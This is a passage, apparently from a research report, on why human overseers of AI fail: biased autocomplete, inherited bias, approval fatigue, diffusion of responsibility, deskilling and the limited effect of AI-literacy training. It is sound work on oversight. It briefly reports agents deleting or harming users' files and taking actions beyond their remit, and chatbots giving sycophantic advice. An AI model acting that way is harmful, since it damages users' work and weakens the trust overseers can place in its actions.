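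*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of its influence.

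The researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and debriefed others afterwards, but neither measure prevented the change in attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments and affected people of all political leanings. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion end up writing the biased view themselves, and people tend to adjust their opinions to fit what they have written.

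There is no agreed right answer on the death penalty, so a change of opinion about it is not an error in the way a missed tumour is. The survey also came soon after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasted. But overseers often have to write reasons for their decisions. If an official uses an assistant whose sentence completions favour rejecting a claim, he may finish the report more convinced than the file warrants, and believe he reached that view by himself.

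AI text can also influence people who did not ask for it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw AI summaries above or among search results moved towards the summaries' position on four debated topics, compared with people who saw no summary. The effect on attitudes was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

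People can learn an AI's mistakes and repeat them after they stop using it, an effect researchers call inherited bias. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this with a simulated medical classification task. Some participants received advice from an AI that systematically made the same kind of error. When they later classified cases alone, they still made that kind of error more often than people who had never received the advice.

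People could inherit an AI's bias through ordinary learning. A trainee who sees an experienced colleague classify a pattern as harmless will reasonably start to do the same, and she will copy his mistakes if nobody corrects them. Everyone who uses an AI can learn the same wrong rule from it. Inherited bias differs from losing skill through disuse because the person has learned something false.

Inherited bias weakens two common safeguards. If a hospital switches off a faulty system and asks its radiologists to work alone until the developer repairs it, their readings may still contain some of the system's errors. If the hospital tests the system against the judgements of radiologists who have used it for a year, the two may agree partly because the radiologists learned from the system, and the test will make it look more accurate than it is. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation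 in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI assistance can also reduce scrutiny while human oversight still appears robust.

### When the system learns from its users

If developers train an AI on people's judgements and those people then learn from the AI, a bias can grow with each round. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot demonstrated the parts of this feedback loop in experiments published in 2024. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked happy or sad on average, and they leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI trained on their answers leaned further that way. New participants who worked with this AI became more biased, and people often underestimated how much it had influenced them.

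An AI can exaggerate a small bias without any fault in its programming. If people label an ambiguous image "sad" 53% of the time, a system that always gives the most likely label will call it "sad" every time.

A simple model shows how fast such a loop could grow. Suppose that officials overestimate the fraud risk of one group by *h* percentage points, that an AI trained on their judgements multiplies this error by *a*, and that officials who use the AI move a share *w* of the way towards its estimate. Their new error is

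(1 − w)h + w·a·h = h(1 + w(a − 1)).

If the officials' first error is 4 points, the AI multiplies it by 1.5 (*a* = 1.5) and the officials move 40% of the way towards the AI's judgement (*w* = 0.4), their error grows to 4.8 points. If developers then retrain the AI on the officials' new judgements each round, and *a* and *w* stay the same, the error grows by a fifth each time and reaches about 8.3 points after four rounds. The error does not grow if the AI copies the officials' bias without amplifying it (*a* = 1) or if the officials ignore the AI (*w* = 0).

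Real systems need not behave this way, because developers can train an AI on the outcomes of investigations instead of officials' opinions. This helps only if the same bias does not affect whom officials choose to investigate. The loop is most dangerous when an organisation treats its overseers' approvals as proof that the AI was right and trains the next version on those approvals.

### Correcting an influence that one doesn't notice

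An overseer can correct for an AI's influence only if she knows that it changed her judgement, in which direction and by how much. Suppose she estimates 30% after seeing an AI's figure of 50%. If she would have said 20% on her own, she should consider whether the AI's figure justified the change. If she would have said 30% anyway, there is nothing to correct. She can't tell which is true from her final estimate alone. Lowering every estimate by 10 points to be safe would introduce a new error wherever the AI had no effect.

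Experience may not help people notice how AI influences them. Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The agents anchored on the prices as heavily as the students. The students admitted it, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Requarth argues that an expert may recognise a wrong suggestion from an AI without noticing that the AI has changed which questions she thinks are important.

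Knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it either. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, which Requarth also describes, a computer praised people for their performance in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played, but these people still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did.

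A more specific prompt to reflect worked better in an experiment by Ren (2026), reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*. Some of the 342 students at a Chinese university answered reasoning questions alone, while others consulted ChatGPT after giving a first answer. Half of those who used ChatGPT completed a short reflection exercise before giving their final answer. The students who reflected accepted 40% of ChatGPT's wrong advice, compared with 62% for those who did not, and they judged more accurately how much they had relied on it.

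The students in Ren's experiment recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, so when they were prompted to reflect, they could compare their two answers. People who wrote with autocomplete had no earlier version of their text to compare. The experiment covered short academic tasks in a single session, so it can't show whether the students would keep reflecting without prompts.

Training overseers to notice when they feel influenced has a basic weakness, because people often feel nothing unusual when they are being influenced. A habit triggered by something visible is more promising. For example, whenever a claim has a risk score, a benefits official could learn to write down his own view of the claim before opening the score. His manager could also hide the score in a random sample of cases and compare his decisions in those cases with his decisions when he saw the score. This would show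 the score's average influence on him, even if he had never noticed it.

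## Fatigue, blurred responsibility and lost skill

An overseer can let an error through even if the AI has not influenced her judgement. She may be too tired to read the output, assume that a colleague will check it, or lack the skill to see what is wrong with it. Anyone who reads the record will see only that she approved a wrong output, which looks like automation bias.

The cause of an error matters because it determines what would have prevented it. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent run a command that deletes the wrong folder.

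| Why he approved it | What might have stopped him |
|---|---|
| He trusted the agent too much | Knowing how often it makes such mistakes |
| He was tired of requests | Seeing this request first instead of fiftieth |
| He couldn't tell what the command did | A request that named the folder |
| He thought a colleague would check | Knowing that nobody would |
| He no longer knew the project well | Recent practice working on it himself |

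A course on automation bias would help mainly with the first of these.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to a task in which little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

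People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they are not tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

Missing a larger share isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose that every output makes a reviewer more or less suspicious, that her suspicion follows a normal distribution, and that wrong outputs score *d* standard deviations higher on average than right ones. She overrides everything above a cut-off. If a share *q* of outputs is wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes when her cut-off, in standard deviations above the average right output, is

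d/2 + ln((1 − q)/q)/d.

The table shows the results for *d* = 2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best cut-off | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden | Missed errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones in every row. She misses 90% of the errors in the last row because lowering her cut-off would add far more overrides of correct outputs than of wrong ones.

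This is sensible only if a missed error is no worse than a needless override. If it is *k* times as bad, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − q)/(kq)). With 1% of outputs wrong and *k* = 99, the best cut-off returns to 1.0. She should then miss only 16% of the errors and accept about 157 needless overrides per 1,000 cases. A reviewer who misses most rare errors may therefore be underestimating how bad a missed error is compared with a needless override, which her manager can correct by telling her. If she has stopped paying attention, she has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and lowering her cut-off won't fix that.

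### Approving an agent's actions

Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests less carefully after approving many of them. Coding agents can cause it by asking for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

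The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The comparison with plans is also weak, since people may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

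An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check. It compared the testers and the check only on dangerous commands, so the results don't show how many harmless ones each would block.

The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful in real projects. The decline within sessions is also uncertain, because testers who click without reading get through more requests, and careless people may therefore have been more common among those who reached 50 requests.

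Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it doesn't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests in their daily work, or they may not have understood the command. A break after every 50 requests could at best return testers to their early performance, when about 17% didn't approve the command.

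In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved each of an agent's actions individually did better than Anthropic's testers. They refused 142 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, or about 60%. The tasks were different, but each person also saw seven such actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one. The higher refusal rate is consistent with people being more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

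Even a rested reviewer could not properly judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

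Frequent approval may not even mean that people are content with what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants examined an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask less often about actions the user had stopped reading.

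### Who is responsible

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could.

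The same thing could happen when an organisation adds a second reviewer. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 40%. Two such reviewers working independently will both miss only 16%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 35%, they will both miss about 42%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37%.

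This can happen even if neither reviewer trusts the AI. Each may suspect that it makes mistakes and still expect the other to find them, so a warning about the AI would not help. It might help to tell each reviewer which errors she alone must look for. An automated check could make people relax in the same way, but the 1968 experiment can't show that it does because its bystanders were human.

After a failure, responsibility may instead fall on one person. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her as saying that a human in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions.

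Suppose a benefits official must approve 240 decisions in an eight-hour day. He has two minutes per case, but a file takes ten minutes to read. If he approves a wrongful refusal, an inquiry will find his name on it and may conclude that he relied too much on the AI. Training him to be more critical won't give him enough time to read the files.

Some overseers deserve blame because they had the time, information and authority to stop an error but did not check. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that a surgeon remains responsible for an operation even if an AI wrongly recommended it. That is reasonable for a surgeon who can examine the patient and refuse to operate, but an official with two minutes per case has much less control over the result.

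### Tutors without a clear goal

Overseers may also do poor work because nobody has told them what good work is. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their teaching, the tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and wrote feedback on at least five of them a week.

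The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and described it as "boring" and "like a chore". They couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do, including how much help it should give. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

In week 9 the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and receive comments on their feedback. They also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, which made it explain less and give less away in its hints. The tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and in questionnaires all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

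The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, so it can't show that boredom made them worse overseers. It also covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, which is too little to establish how well each change worked.

It does show that inconsistent judgements need not come from a bias, since these tutors had no stated standard to depart from. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can make a standard visible but can't supply one. Someone with authority over the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Until then, training tutors to be more accurate would be pointless, because there is nothing to measure their accuracy against.

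### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several ironies of automation. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. These failures are the most difficult moments, and the operator is badly prepared for them because the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept her in practice.

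The same problem may affect overseers. A radiologist needs her own skill at reading images to check an AI's reading. If using the AI weakens that skill, she will check it less well, and a more reliable AI gives her less reason to practise. If Bainbridge was right, people who have grown used to an AI should do worse without it than they did before they started using it.

The best-known test is a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either before or after their clinics began using an AI detection system. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, Sánchez reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

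The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the later procedures may have involved different patients, or the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives this warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors lost a skill, either. Romańczyk speculated to Fortune (2025) that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A doctor who is used to a box appearing around each growth may search less thoroughly but still recognise every growth she looks at. She would need to resume the habit of searching thoroughly, which is easier than relearning a skill.

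A later trial in Norway did not find a lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
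|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so any decline may have worn off.

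The Norwegian result does not prove that skills are safe. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. They also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have paid too little attention to it for their skills to suffer. The inexperienced doctors were, on average, 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill.

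Trainees could be affected differently, because they may never acquire the skill. In an editorial that offers no new data, Vaishya and Vaish worry that a junior surgeon could become good at verifying an AI's plan for a fracture without learning to make one. They point to aviation, where the American regulator tells pilots to keep up their manual flying skills despite automation.

### How reliance changes with use

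Using an AI for a long time may change how well people work both with and without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a separate measure for each. The habituation effect compares people who have had the AI all along with people using it for the first time. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it.

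Suppose officials decide 80% of cases correctly if they have never used a system, 88% when they first use it, 84% after a year with it, and 75% if they then lose it. The immediate benefit is 8 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the skilling effect is −5. A one-day experiment would find only the 8-point benefit, which falls to 4 points after a year. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

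The colonoscopy studies concern effects on skill, whereas the psychologist Nicolas Spatola's experiments on AI assistance concern habituation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate for themselves. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors.

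Spatola's article gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Relying more on a system after a series of right answers is partly reasonable. Missing an obvious error is harder to defend, and it suggests that people had stopped looking, as in cognitive surrender. A researcher could test whether they had also lost the ability to see such errors by giving them the same problems without the AI. If they solved the problems as well as people who had never used it, they had kept the ability.

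### Evidence that people adapt

People sometimes rely less on an AI as they get used to it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) followed university teaching assistants who could use AI drafts when they wrote feedback on students' homework. Over a semester, the share of their feedback that used a draft fell from about 60% to 34%, and their ratings of the drafts' usefulness also fell. In interviews, some said the drafts created extra work. They seem to have learned how useful the tool was to them, but the fall in use doesn't show that they got better at telling good drafts from bad ones.

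Developers may adapt by supervising agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped reading routine requests so that they could watch for signs that the whole task was going wrong, so their greater use of automatic approval doesn't by itself show that experience made them careless. The data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up.

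Learning with AI may even improve later work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later procedures than doctors who had learned without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

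Adapting well depends on finding out about mistakes. A developer whose agent breaks a program will often notice within minutes, and can change how he supervises it. The benefits official may get no such feedback, and without it he can't tell whether he is getting faster with experience because he has become more skilled or because he has stopped checking.

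## Warnings and AI literacy courses

An overseer who gets no feedback on her decisions can still learn about an AI's mistakes if someone tells her. A developer can put a one-sentence warning on the screen, or an employer can send her on an AI literacy course, which teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output.

An overseer may learn about these biases from a warning or course and still behave as she did before. Even if she accepts fewer wrong outputs afterwards, she may only have become more sceptical of all outputs, so a good test also counts the correct outputs she rejects.

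### Wrong instructions and missing alarms

In an early test from aviation research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people who monitored an automated system alone. Some participants received training about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors, where people followed a wrong directive, but not omission errors, where they missed a problem the system had not flagged. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

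One plausible reason for the difference is that a commission error starts with a visible directive, which can remind a trained person to check the other instruments before she acts. An omission error comes with no such prompt. To avoid it, she has to keep looking for problems the whole time she is working, which people find hard to sustain.

Avoiding omission errors also takes more work. Suppose an AI marks 50 of 1,000 scans as suspicious. A radiologist who has learned to double-check its marks has to look again at 50 scans. To find the tumours the AI missed, she has to read the other 950 as carefully as she would without it.

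Researchers could test the first explanation by giving trained people neutral reminders, at random moments, to check for problems. If they then caught more of the problems that the system missed, the lack of a cue was probably the cause. Later experiments on warnings and AI literacy reveal little about omission errors, because most of them gave people an AI answer for every case and measured whether they followed it.

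### Four minutes of reading about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. This took a little over four minutes on average. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described ChatGPT and its strengths, in about a minute.

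All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, four right and four wrong. They decided whether to use each answer, and if they declined it, they chose from four others.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Gap between accepting right and wrong answers | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

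The pupils who read the full text rejected significantly more right answers, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones. They seemed worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (last row), though in such a small trial this could be chance.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text just made pupils less willing to trust ChatGPT overall, because they would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too, but the trial was too small to rule that out. Judging by the spread of the pupils' scores, the text's true effect on how often they accepted wrong answers could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Both results would be unsurprising if the text made pupils 10 or 15 points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

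The measure of underreliance was also strict. The four other options never included ChatGPT's answer, so a pupil who declined a right answer to solve the puzzle herself could not choose it afterwards, even if she reached the same result. A text that encouraged pupils to think for themselves could therefore raise measured underreliance without worsening their judgement. The groups may also have differed in how careful their pupils were, because the researchers excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. A school that gave the text to everyone would have careless readers as well.

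Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and chose the right one in 22 of those cases, not much more often than if they had guessed among the four options. A warning can make people doubt an answer, but they still need the skill to find a better one.

The pupils who read the full text felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they may have known already. They spent no longer on their decisions than the other pupils.

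Some earlier texts worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 study in which Chiang and Yin reduced overreliance by warning people that a model did worse on unfamiliar data. Unlike a general list of ChatGPT's faults, that warning gave people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

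### Warning people about a biased classifier

Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments showed that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested in three experiments whether a warning prevents this. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and classified tissue images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours, and right on the rest. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

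In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the other two experiments, they gave some participants a more general warning that AI systems can help reduce human error but are not infallible and can be biased. Unwarned participants read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

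| Experiment | Group | People | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning but never any AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

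Warned people made fewer of these errors in every comparison, but only the second experiment shows a clear benefit both with the AI and afterwards. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still helped once the AI was off, because by then only the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and that difference was not significant either. Since warned people did better in all three experiments, a warning probably gives some protection afterwards, though how much is uncertain.

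In the second experiment, the warning seems to have helped people tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Warned people followed fewer wrong suggestions and did no worse on images where the AI was right. On the hardest of those images, both groups made errors about 6% of the time.

The paper recommends telling users how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. People who heard "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who heard "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found that giving people a figure made them less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whichever way the researchers phrased it.

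Knowing the error rate was not enough to prevent errors. Participants who received no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they had followed more wrong suggestions than any other group. An overseer can use an error rate to decide how much to trust a system on average, but she still has to find out which outputs are wrong.

The AI's mistakes were easy to spot in the tissue images, which may be why the warning did so little harm. People without AI misclassified only 4% of the images that misled people using it, so a warned person who looked at the image would usually see that the AI was wrong, whereas the Estonian pupils had to solve a puzzle to check the AI's answer.

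Suppose a warning leads an overseer to check an extra 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. If her checks catch 95% of the wrong ones and overturn 2% of the right ones, she fixes 19 errors and adds about 4. On a harder task, her checks might catch 50% and overturn 20%, so she would fix 10 errors and add 36. The extra checking reduces errors only in the first case. A warning may have no effect when people have no separate answer to check, as with the biased autocomplete that shifted writers' opinions.

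The warnings also had no clear effect on new, ambiguous cases. Some images in the last part of the task had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people classified these in the direction of the AI's bias 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, but the difference was not significant.

### Urging people to be sceptical

A stronger kind of warning is to ask people to distrust the AI. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They first did this alone and then, on another day, with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% and then recovered.

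All participants learned that the AI performed well but could make errors. The researchers encouraged one group to use the AI's advice. They told the other group to use it cautiously, to trust their intuition as a sign of possible errors, and to decide for themselves when to rely on it.

Peters and Scharlau measured how well people told the two kinds of image apart, on a scale where zero means guessing. The table shows how much this score changed when people had advice.

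| | Encouraged to use the AI | Urged to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice. The other two differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and both groups accepted about the same share of the advice. Peters told TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, that the instruction had "hardly any impact" on how people used the advice. That is a fairer summary than calling scepticism harmful, because the loss was small and the difference was reversed in one of the four experiments.

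The test was also mild, because both groups had heard that the AI made errors and the sceptical group received its instructions before the 216-image task began. Peters and Scharlau point to a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout. A permanent reminder is more like the nudges that researchers later tried on physicians than like teaching, because it is present when people decide and they don't have to remember it.

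Participants noticed when the advice got worse. They reported less trust and more distrust during that period, but they performed about the same afterwards as before.

### A workshop and a lesson on sycophancy

Longer teaching may have a larger effect. Clerc and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French middle-school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not, according to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*. The workshop explained how language models work and why they produce false, biased or sycophantic answers. It also taught habits such as giving the system more context and asking follow-up questions.

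When the pupils later used a chatbot for science tasks, those who had attended judged more accurately whether its answers were correct. They also asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%), but this is less relevant because it suggests that they remembered the lesson and doesn't show that they accepted fewer wrong answers.

The trained pupils may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Or they may have become more suspicious of every answer, which would often make them right if many of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Separate results for right and wrong answers would settle this. If the pupils or their teachers chose who attended, the trained group may also have been more able or more interested from the start. AI for Education, which runs workshops of this kind itself, calls the gains modest.

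Teaching can also target a single fault in AI systems. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught 60 people with little chatbot experience how to get less sycophantic advice. Participants worked through two emergency scenarios before the lesson and two after it. In each, they ranked items by how useful they would be, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking.

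In one experiment, all 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general tips on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment tested these extra techniques and can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helps on its own.

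People whose first rankings were worse also got worse advice from the AI, and their final rankings suffered when it repeated their mistakes. After the lesson on sycophancy, the AI was less likely to put a wrongly chosen item in the same position as the user had, with odds about three quarters lower than in the other group. For example, if the AI would otherwise have copied the position half the time, it would now do so about a fifth of the time.

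But the AI still included as many of the users' wrong items in its advice, and final rankings were no more accurate. Part of the fall in copying may also be due to chance. By one measure of similarity, the group that took the lesson had started with advice that matched their own rankings more closely, and unusually high values tend to fall when measured again.

This lesson tried to improve the advice, whereas the warnings tried to change how people responded to it. Better advice could help an overseer who asks a chatbot to check her work, because its agreement is stronger evidence that she is right if her answer hasn't influenced it. She could prevent that influence more reliably by not telling the chatbot her answer. The lesson advised users to leave out their own assumptions, but after a back-and-forth discussion the AI still repeated no fewer of their mistakes.

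### People who already know more about AI

Some researchers compare people who already differ in AI literacy. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) found that programmers with higher AI literacy took less of an AI's advice. The difference was largest for bad advice but not limited to it. These programmers seem to have been both better at telling good advice from bad and somewhat more reluctant to take an AI's advice in general.

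In the experiment planned for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants would write Python code for three tasks, see a solution from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then revise their own. For half of them, the solution to the second task would contain invented column names, because Copilot could not see the data file and had to guess them. A programmer who understood this would know to check the names against the file.

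Leffrang and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire rather than teaching it. People who score highly may also be better programmers or more careful in general. The plan adjusts for programming skill, age and attitudes to AI, but it can't adjust for everything that leads someone to learn about AI, so the result is weak evidence of what a course would do. The same is true of a 2021 study of clinicians, cited by Puppart and Aru. The clinicians least familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those most familiar with it to choose the treatment an AI recommended.

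Teaching people about AI can also make them rely on it more. In a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues, people who had read about AI delegated about 14 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI generally improved their results, so the extra delegation probably helped, but it doesn't show that they became better at spotting errors.

Teaching people to prompt an AI may do harm when the AI is wrong. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers designed one of the tasks, a business problem, to be beyond GPT-4's ability. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting. The overview may have led consultants to use the model more or to feel surer of its answers. It taught them how to get more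 out of the tool, so the result raises a concern about prompting courses but doesn't show that teaching people about AI errors backfires.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The longest course in any of these studies lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed this course.

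The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
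|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

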